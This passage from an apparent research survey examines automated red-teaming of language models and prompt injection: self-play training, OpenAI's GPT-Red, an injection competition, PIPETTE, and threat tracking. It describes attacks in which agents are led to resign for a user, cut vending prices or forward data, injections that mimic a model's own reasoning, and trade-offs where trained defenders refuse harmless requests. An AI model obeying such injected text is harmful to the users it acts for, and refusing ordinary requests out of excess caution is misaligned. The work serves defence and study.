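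For the experiments they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from which others had removed the safety training. They compared self-play with training the same model only as a defender, against a fixed set of prompts. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates on three collections of jailbreaks, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless requests that looked suspicious:

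| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 47.8% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Meta's own safety-trained version | 67.5% | 22.3% | 53.3% | 98.4% |
| Defender trained on fixed prompts | 43.2% | 25.1% | 45.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play | 24.0% | 13.8% | 39.6% | 80.6% |
| Self-play without hidden drafts | 6.2% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 47.0% |

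(The third and fourth models also trained on ordinary conversations, to keep their answers natural.)

Defenders trained on fixed prompts soon gave safe answers to nearly all of them, but did worse than the self-play model on all three collections of new prompts. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a defender that never changed kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from unrelated requests.

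Some of self-play's advantage probably comes from greater caution, since the self-play model refused 19% of the harmless requests, compared with 11% for the defender trained on fixed prompts. The version without hidden drafts was the safest but refused more than half of these requests. Both models that also trained on conversations became worse at following detailed instructions, and their scores on one test fell from 73.8% to about 59%, although their general knowledge hardly changed. The three jailbreak collections are also static, so these results don't show how the self-play model would do against an attacker that adapts to it.

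### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues applied self-play at a much larger scale, mostly to prompt injection. A round of GPT-Red's training goes like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender model, a place where an outsider could insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft as often as its budget allows.
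3. It submits one final attack, and the system discards the earlier attempts.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, in which case it earns no reward.
5. The system inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
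7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, where models learn to browse the web, handle email and calendars, call software functions and write code. Wallace and colleagues turned these into security exercises by letting the attacker edit one search result, email or unimportant file, so the defender faces attacks in much the same kinds of work it will do for customers. Other tasks include direct injections, jailbreaks, and attacks hidden in images such as a scanned receipt.

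Without the validity checks, an attacker trained only to win would learn to cheat. It could edit a part of the task that no outsider controls, or paste harmful text into a jailbreak and ask only for a translation. The checks combine fixed rules with judgements by language models. For example, if the attacker replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the defender needs for its task.

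The rewards also differ from those in Self-RedTeam. A defender that abandons its task as soon as something looks suspicious stops the attack but earns no reward. Because both players can lose, the game isn't zero-sum and the equilibrium guarantee doesn't carry over. This matters more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because refusing to read a hostile email also means not doing what the user asked.

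In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders at once, including some that resisted different kinds of attack. An attacker that can't rely on one kind of attack has to find each model's particular weaknesses. When they trained an early version against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others.

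GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent main models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run of its kind. They also compared three attackers in a smaller, controlled experiment: one untrained, one untrained but able to query the defender, and one trained by self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

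OpenAI finished GPT-Red, then used it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's main training run. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, so outsiders can't use it to attack other models.

### The competition that supplied the scenarios

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and with government institutes from Britain and the United States. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models; 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

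Each of the 41 scenarios starts partway through an agent's work and gives the participant one place to insert text. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email in the same inbox. The participant tries to make the agent mark an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

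The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over the whole competition, participants broke Opus at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information real attackers often lack. The organisers had also switched off reasoning for most of the models, which may have made them easier to fool.

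Attacks on strong models transferred best. The 44 collected attacks that beat Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, whereas none of those that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. This supports OpenAI's choice to train GPT-Red against robust defenders, because attacks that beat a strong model seem more likely to expose a weakness that many models share.

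### GPT-Red against people and new targets

Wallace and colleagues report in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In their paper, they describe the same comparison as an average attack success rate, so it isn't entirely clear what the percentages count. OpenAI ran the test on its own copy of the competition, and the human red-teamers had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most other models because it was added partway through.

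GPT-Red's lead came partly from being able to test its attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, although the humans had been able to try an attack and revise it. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could query the target and revise, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

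GPT-Red also attacked a real system that it had not trained on, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to improve.

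### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all its attempts | 99.95% |
| GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | More than 96% |
| Saved attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% |
| Attacks, datasets and domains held out of training | 50% to 89% |
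| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | 100% |

The 96% comes from the same setting as the comparison with people, and means that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards used in its products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. The 99.95% is an average over every attempt, including many early drafts that GPT-Red later improved.

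The third row had the largest improvement, since GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. The hostile text in these attacks looks like the model's own chain of thought, so the model treats the attacker's conclusion as one it had already reached and acts on it. An early version of GPT-Red found this method. People in the competition also used it, and its 4.3% success rate was the highest of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

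The held-out tests are the best evidence of how GPT-5.6 handles new attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset in each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 failed between 11% and 50% of the time on these tests, though some of those failures came from grading errors and ambiguous tasks. Its training therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but much less completely than one would expect from the 96% and 99.95% figures.

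Participants wrote the human attacks for older models, so the perfect score on replayed attacks doesn't show what the same people could do against GPT-5.6.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to run most of the tests. If GPT-Red never produces a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 won't learn to resist it, and the tests won't reveal the gap. Holding some of GPT-Red's attacks out of training only partly reduces this problem, because they come from the same attacker. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence of GPT-5.6's robustness in those areas.

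It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI had used precursors of GPT-Red to train several of the models between them. All the figures in the table are OpenAI's own measurements. GPT-5.4, one of those models, was about as robust as Claude Opus 4.6 in Jain and colleagues' contests, which OpenAI did not run, so OpenAI's method had not given it a clear lead at that stage.

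OpenAI reports that the extra robustness didn't reduce GPT-5.6's general ability or make it refuse more legitimate requests. If so, GPT-5.6 avoided the trade-off in Liu and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the defenders in its training also had to finish their tasks.

### Browser agents and other developers

OpenAI had already used a trained attacker to protect Atlas, a browser whose agent can click, type and send email on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's predicted reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before submitting it.

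That record includes reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders, so the company's attacker learns more from each failure than a criminal could. OpenAI hopes that this access, along with its computing power, will let it find attacks before outsiders do.

In one attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, a hostile email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Some other attacks took the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained the agent on the new attacks, sent the updated model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The announcement contains no attack success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt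 injection, which it compares to online scams.

Other developers use similar methods. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *PIPETTE* that Google has combined automated red teaming with adversarial training to protect Gemini from indirect injections. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a model trained by reinforcement learning to resist malicious inputs. Anthropic has also tested its models with Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan, according to Dziemian and colleagues.

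The competition gives some idea of how well these companies' models resist attack, but not of how much adversarial training contributed. Attacks on the three Claude models succeeded in between 0.5% and 1.3% of attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison favours the newer model, because the collection includes attacks that people had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed on Gemini 3 Pro.

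### Why more attacks can teach less

An attacker that succeeds often can still be a poor source of training data. Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on more attacks had turned out easier to hijack. The finding comes from He and colleagues, who compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two tools that train a language model to write prompt injections. Yin, Geng and colleagues had designed PISmith to test defences (*PISmith*, 2026).

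Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke the model on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke it on 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using a fixed attack and two adaptive searches that neither copy had been trained on. They repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and with two training methods, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of correct behaviour.

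The table shows the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks. The last column is for the attack collection of PIPETTE, their own system:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
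| Llama, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings. But with 40 tasks, each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four differences amount to only one or two tasks. Only the first is large, at 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11, and even that could partly be chance. The experiment also compares agents trained on different collections, so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks made an agent weaker than it was before training.

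The agent that did better in the first row also completed fewer ordinary tasks. The Qwen model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of them, compared with 60.8% for the one trained on PISmith's and 61.9% for the original. An agent that gives up more often may also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions, which could explain part of the gap in the first row.

He and colleagues blame mode collapse. When a tool reuses one trick across tasks, such as claiming that the user's request is already complete, its collection of attacks grows but the agent learns little from each further version. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the tool satisfied such features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) similarly criticises most earlier injection attackers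 for being designed for success and few queries, with diversity left implicit.

To measure variety in the tricks themselves, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent. They turned the descriptions into vectors and looked for a small set of basic techniques that could be combined to reproduce them, by minimising

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · (sum of the absolute values in Γ)

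X contains the descriptions, D contains the basic techniques, and Γ gives how much of each technique goes into each description. The first term penalises a poor match. The second penalises combinations of many techniques, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques in a collection explained attacks from outside it. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after early training. Both tools therefore seem to have stopped finding many new techniques. He and colleagues had not checked the ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that the lack of variety fully explains the difference between the agents.

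PIPETTE uses the same rating to reward new techniques. Its attacker earns a bonus of

success × (1 − coverage)

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and coverage is how well the known techniques explain it. A working attack with a coverage of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, and one with a coverage of 0.2 earns 0.8. The system regularly adds new techniques to its list, so the bonus for a new trick soon shrinks.

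PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust agent in all four settings. Its collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so having more attacks isn't harmful in itself. Their size makes it harder to say how much of the improvement came from variety rather than quantity.

GPT-Red's developers rely on a large group of defenders to keep its attacks varied. Their evidence that the attacks are varied is mostly their own reading of them, plus the experiment with nine defenders. GPT-Red's high success rates aren't evidence of variety, because an attacker with one very effective trick would also succeed often.

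PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole task, so an agent that obeys an injection gets the same zero as one that ignores it but stops too early. PIPETTE adds a score for each token the agent writes:

log [p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it)]

The score is positive for tokens that the model would be more likely to write if someone had pointed out the injection and told it to continue with the user's task. The developer can compute this score during training because they know where the injection is, but the agent gets no such hint in use. After this training, Qwen completed 64.9% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than before.

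He and colleagues then tested the complete system with adaptive searches of up to about 250 attempts per task. The stronger search hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before training and 10% after. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate fell from 70% to 5%. These are large improvements, but the attacker was a small, 4-billion-parameter model, and its instructions didn't explain how PIPETTE works. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON more often when it was given a description of how MELON works.

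## Does automation make threats harder to track?

He et al. needed a language model to count the different tricks in a few thousand attacks, even though their own experiments had produced all of them. Defenders outside the laboratory have the same problem, but with attacks from strangers, on systems they can only partly observe.

Tracking a threat takes several kinds of work. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant forward invoices to a stranger. Someone has to notice the attack, although the user may never see the instruction. When another suspicious email arrives, an analyst has to decide whether it is the same attack reworded. Defenders also want to know how many such emails there are and who sends them. They have to check that a fix has worked and describe the attack so other companies can look for it.

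The argument that automation makes this work harder has three premises:

1. Automated attackers produce more attacks than people do, and more varied ones.
2. Defenders track attacks by recognising that a new one resembles an old one.
3. A new variant costs less to make than to catalogue.

If all three are true, unrecognised attacks pile up faster than defenders can deal with them. Antivirus companies have faced a similar problem for decades, because some malware changes its own code to avoid matching a list of known files.

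### Many attacks from few recipes

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent built by their security company, Dreadnode. An operator tells it in plain language what to test. The agent picks from more than 45 attack algorithms and 450 ways of disguising a request, runs the attacks, has a judge model score the answers and records the results.

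Dheekonda and colleagues tried their agent on Llama Scout, a mid-size open model from Meta, with 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. The agent completed 674 attacks in about three hours, or about one every 16 seconds, and the operator wrote no code. The researchers say such work used to take weeks, but they didn't compare the agent with human experts. They expect a full assessment with more algorithms and goals to take days.

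The evidence for the speed is stronger than for the reported success rate of 85%. Of the 674 attacks, 401 produced a full jailbreak, 20 partial compliance and 253 a refusal, so only 62% succeeded even partly. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" that the software recorded, which is 152 more than the full and partial successes combined. Exactly 152 findings had the lowest severity rating, so the headline rate seems to count 152 refusals as successes. The same model, one of Moonshot AI's Kimi series, both wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

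A rate for Llama Scout is weak evidence about stronger models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks over several turns succeeded 88.3% of the time against the weakest of 15 commercial models, but 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6.

Dheekonda said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the model underlying Dreadnode's agent also sometimes refused to put a test together because it interpreted the operator's goal as harmful. Dreadnode used Kimi for this reason. An attacker would face the same refusals and could avoid them the same way, so they are a minor obstacle.

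The 674 attacks used at most 15 combinations of algorithm and disguise. They were generated by three algorithms (Crescendo, TAP and a graph-based relative of TAP), and each was either left undisguised or given one of four disguises. An analyst who can recognise the combination behind each prompt has at most 15 cases to track instead of hundreds.

Other automated attackers also repeat themselves. The search that broke 12 defences used only strategies that Nasr and colleagues had seen before, and Zorz reported in November 2026 that a large haul of injections may be mostly one attack. Developers can design for variety, as PIPETTE's did, but a criminal with one working trick has little reason to. Automation therefore clearly increases the number of attacks, but only sometimes their variety.

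### Traces in the logs

Sending many attacks should make an attacker easier to notice. Dreadnode's agent sent 7,727 prompts in three hours, about 43 a minute. If they all came from one account, a company that monitors its service would almost certainly notice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes outer layers in Facebook's spam detection that are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries.

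However, some automated attackers need very few attempts. The red-teaming agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) attacked agents that work with customer records. About 37% of its attacks succeeded in the first round and over 85% within three. An attack that takes only three messages is hard to spot in a log.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hacking groups linked to China that use scripts to register accounts with AI companies, or relay software to pool accounts from several of them. The groups mostly wanted cheap, anonymous access to models as tools, but the same set-up makes attacks harder to attribute and would make one attacker's attempts look like the activity of many customers.

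Attackers can best avoid leaving traces by developing an injection away from the victim's system, either on an open model or on their own account with the same product. The victim receives only the finished version, so their logs contain a single email. The number of attempts therefore helps defenders notice someone trying to jailbreak a hosted chatbot, but does little to help them notice an indirect injection.

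Even when traces exist, an operator may misread them. Help Net Security points out that authorised testing by an agent looks very similar to an attack by an agent, and that tools for detecting either are still underdeveloped.

### Recognising wording and behaviour

The simplest way to recognise an attack is by its signature, a fixed pattern such as a phrase or a kind of link. For example, Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the user's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored this in its memory, it could affect the user's later conversations.

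In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The wording varied, but every prompt had to tell the assistant to store something, so Microsoft could publish a search for links that open an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "citation". It also traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. In this case, automation made the attack more common but also easier to recognise, because everyone who uses the same tool leaves a similar pattern.

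*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of recurrence. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, and the results of two services that scan the internet for connected machines, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the 31,206 matches and found 15,387 real injections. They then replaced details such as numbers with placeholders and grouped prompts that shared most of their words. Of the resulting 363 templates, 54 covered 95% of the injections and 144 appeared only once.

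This shows a lot of repetition, but the method favours that result because it searches for known phrases. Many of the attacks that beat filters in Nasr and colleagues' study read like ordinary office notes, so such a search would probably miss them. The search therefore establishes that crude injections recur, but not how many well-disguised ones are on the web or whether those recur too.

Behavioural detection avoids this problem by looking at what the agent does. An attacker can have a language model word the invoice instruction in a thousand ways, but every version has to make the assistant send the invoices to the attacker. A rule that stops an assistant from emailing files to a new address right after it reads a stranger's message would catch all of them. It would also stop some legitimate emails, so someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Attackers can also adapt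 to behavioural detectors, as the search did when it got past MELON.

Microsoft (2026) warned in June that a poisoned memory can trigger an action outside its original context, which makes forensic work harder. For example, if an assistant reads a hostile document in March and acts on it in May, an investigator who looks only at the May conversation won't find the cause.

Defenders depend on some feature of an attack recurring, but it doesn't have to be the wording. Automation makes rewording almost effortless, but it does much less to change the tools attackers share or the actions they need an agent to take.

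### What a variant costs each side

Making a new variant is cheap. Each successful jailbreak of Vicuna with PAIR cost about three cents. Checking the results can take much longer than producing them. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check and file each of Dreadnode's 573 findings, the full set would take about 95 hours, while the agent produced it in three hours. The findings need checking because the software labelled 232 of them critical, and some of those labels may be the judge's mistakes.

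But defenders don't have to examine each variant separately. If software sorts the attacks into families and a person reviews one example from each, the cost of tracking is roughly

N · s + F · r

where N is the number of variants, F the number of families, s the cost of sorting one variant by machine and r the cost of one human review. Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections in 363 templates. At ten minutes each, reviewing every injection would take about 2,560 hours, compared with about 60 for one example of each template. (They also had to rule out thousands of false matches, and did much of that in groups too.)

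Defenders can therefore manage many variants as long as F grows much more slowly than N. An attacker can try to make this harder by using a language model to reword every attack, so that software can't group the attacks by shared words. The defender then has to group them by how they work, as He and colleagues did, which takes more work and is less reliable.

Automated attacks are easier to track when defenders run the attacker themselves. Mao and colleagues' system, for instance, recorded a tested explanation with each weakness it found, which gave defenders a catalogue they wouldn't get from an outsider's attacks.

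Automated cataloguing also makes mistakes that spread. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary gives the number of companies involved as over 50, but Microsoft had counted 50 prompts and 31 companies. Anyone who relies on the database for statistics would overstate the number of companies by more than half.

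### Catalogues and vulnerability records

Security teams share descriptions of attacks through public catalogues. MITRE ATLAS, run by an American non-profit, gives each technique an identifier, such as AML.T0080 for poisoning an agent's memory, and collects case studies. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals and access. Both list types of attack rather than individual prompts.

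Broad categories of attack are hard to overwhelm with new variants. Dreadnode's software labelled its findings automatically, and the study's summary lists just two ATLAS techniques, direct prompt injection and jailbreaking. A thousand more variants would have fitted under the same two. But labels this broad give another company almost no indication of what to look for. Microsoft's February report was more useful because it gave the words to search for along with the ATLAS numbers.

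Counts based on ATLAS also need care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) noted that academics had carried out some of the attacks in ATLAS's "real-world" case studies without malice. ATLAS also covers the use of AI as a weapon. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists 12 ATLAS techniques it observed, and only one, jailbreaking, involves getting a model to break its rules. Most of the others are activities such as making deepfakes or registering accounts in bulk.

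The standard record for an ordinary software bug is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry. It usually names a product, the affected versions and the flaw, so that owners can check whether they are affected and install the fix. A weakness to hostile prompts is hard to record in this format. It isn't in any particular line of code, and all of today's language models share its underlying cause, which is that they receive instructions and data in one stream. The attack may work only some of the time. A hosted model can also change without its customers installing anything, so they may not know which version they were using when an attack worked.

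In practice, security records accumulate for the software around the model. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a report by OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. Of the agent projects OWASP tracks, the workflow tool n8n had the most security advisories, at 57, followed by Claude Code at 22. These counts partly reflect how carefully each project reports its bugs. Seven projects release updates at least daily, which makes it hard to track which versions are affected.

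An incident at Amazon shows that the system can work well when the hostile prompt is part of a product. In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, an extension for programmers, contained a prompt telling the AI agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch and a security bulletin two days later, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). A software vendor can't issue a patch that removes a hostile prompt from someone else's website.

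Confirming a fix is harder still, because an attack that works only some of the time can fail several times in a row even if nobody has fixed anything. Prompts that had won Jain and colleagues' contests worked again on the same model 67% of the time. At that rate, the chance of three failures in a row without a fix is under 4%, so three failures are fairly good evidence of a fix. For an attack that works 2% of the time, a tester needs 149 failures in a row to get that chance below 5%.

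Automation helps defenders by making these repeated tests easier to run. But passing a test shows only that one particular text no longer works. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company can solve once and move on from. Tracking it is more a matter of measuring how often attacks succeed over time than of checking off fixed bugs.

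### Attacks on models in real use

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl. It found pranks, requests to AI assistants to summarise a page in a certain way, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. It also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. Google judged them all to be fairly unsophisticated. The malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so it's hard to say how much that matters.

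Google also had trouble counting prompt injections, because most of its initial matches came from articles and research papers on the subject. It needed a language model and then human reviewers to remove them. This difficulty has little to do with how attackers write their prompts.

Khodayari and colleagues give numbers for each purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
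| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from AI systems | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

(An injection can have more than one purpose.)

In the Common Crawl data, about eight pages in a million contained an injection, and site operators had written four fifths of the injections. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models followed the injections at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and around 1% or less when also given the page's structure.

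Many people who write these injections would not consider themselves attackers. The companies in Microsoft's study were legitimate businesses. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider, fought abuse of its service by sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said it would stop. In such cases it is easy to find out who wrote the injection but hard to decide whether to count it as an attack.

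Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes more clearly criminal examples found by the security firm Forcepoint, including a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought identical templates on several websites suggested organised tools.

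State-backed groups seem to have done little against models directly. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) says that, as of February, the company had seen no direct attacks by such groups on leading models or generative AI products, but had seen private companies frequently trying to copy models by querying them. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of leading models and were tampering with the software around them instead. One criminal group had compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different language models, and stolen passwords and keys from its users.

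Google's finding of "no breakthrough" sets a high bar for what counts as one, and it covers a group of products that includes Google's own. The same report describes simple jailbreaks that appear to have worked. Hackers told Gemini they were security experts, and a piece of Android malware contained a fixed prompt with a harmless persona to get Gemini to operate a victim's phone.

Signs of machine-generated attacks on models are rare in this evidence. Google thought that an automated marketing tool had written one of the promotional injections, and Microsoft found the tools that generate buttons. These tools fill in templates, whereas PAIR and GPT-Red run attack loops. The Pravda network, the main suspected poisoner of training data, mostly copies existing articles.

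AI-assisted hacking is distinct from automated attacks on AI models and has gone further. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believes criminals used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The exploit targeted an ordinary administration tool, so the case shows that criminals can automate difficult technical work, but not that they are automating attacks on models.

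In that case, investigators recognised AI's involvement from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. An injection of one or two sentences is too short to contain such clues, so investigators would often be unable to tell whether a machine or a person wrote it. Their failure to find many machine-written injections is therefore only weak evidence that few exist.

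The overall incident counts are also uncertain. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP still ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications. A low number of known incidents could mean that attacks are rare, that they fail, or that victims don't notice them.

### Whether attackers compute gradients

Evidence for automated attacks was already lacking in 2022, when Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers use simple tactics and that companies therefore give defences against adversarial attacks a low priority. They found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The phishing pages they examined used decades-old tricks.

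Their explanation is that attackers pick the cheapest method that works, and expertise can be cheaper than computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Researchers rarely measured such costs. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

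Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't prove their claim. A successful attack may never reach an incident database, and a perturbed file doesn't show how someone computed the perturbation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still argues that the claim is convincing for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. They also can't change network traffic as freely as pixels, because traffic features depend on one another.

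But the claim is about gradients, and attackers can automate attacks without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) counters that an attacker could run a search much like GCG's, but choose changes at random and keep whichever works best.

Language models have done more to make attacks easier. Security practitioners had a saying that real attackers guess, and a language model can now do the guessing without gradients. It also supplies some of the expertise that the contest's teams had to bring themselves. Dreadnode's agent removes much of the remaining work of writing scripts. Google expects such reductions in effort to increase both the scale and the sophistication of injections.

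Attackers won't necessarily use automation everywhere, even as it gets cheaper. If a hacker can get what they want by claiming to be a security expert, an automated search adds nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues' reasoning implies that automated attacks should appear first against systems where simple prompts have stopped working. Those are the best-defended products, and their operators keep the most detailed logs but publish few of them.

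## Is attack automation outpacing defence?

Companies publish few of their logs, so most of the evidence on whether attackers or defenders are gaining comes from tests. Researchers attack one model after another and record how hard each was to break.

### What outpacing would mean

Attackers are outpacing defenders if they can break the newest systems more often each year with the same budget, or if a working attack on those systems takes less money or time. The budget might be $1,000 or ten hours of an expert's time, spent using the best tools available that year. If this budget produces a jailbreak of the best-defended chatbot 20% of the time one year and 40% of the time the next, attackers have gained, even if the newer chatbot blocks every attack from the year before.

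Few published figures fit this definition, because most measure progress in either attack or defence while the other stays fixed. The accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 classifiers under AutoAttack rose from 44.0% to 71.1% between 2017 and 2023, but AutoAttack didn't change, so this shows only that defences improved. The optimisers in *Claudini* were tested on unchanged models, so those results are evidence only of better attacks. Comparing the two rates of progress requires attacking each new system with the methods available when it comes out.

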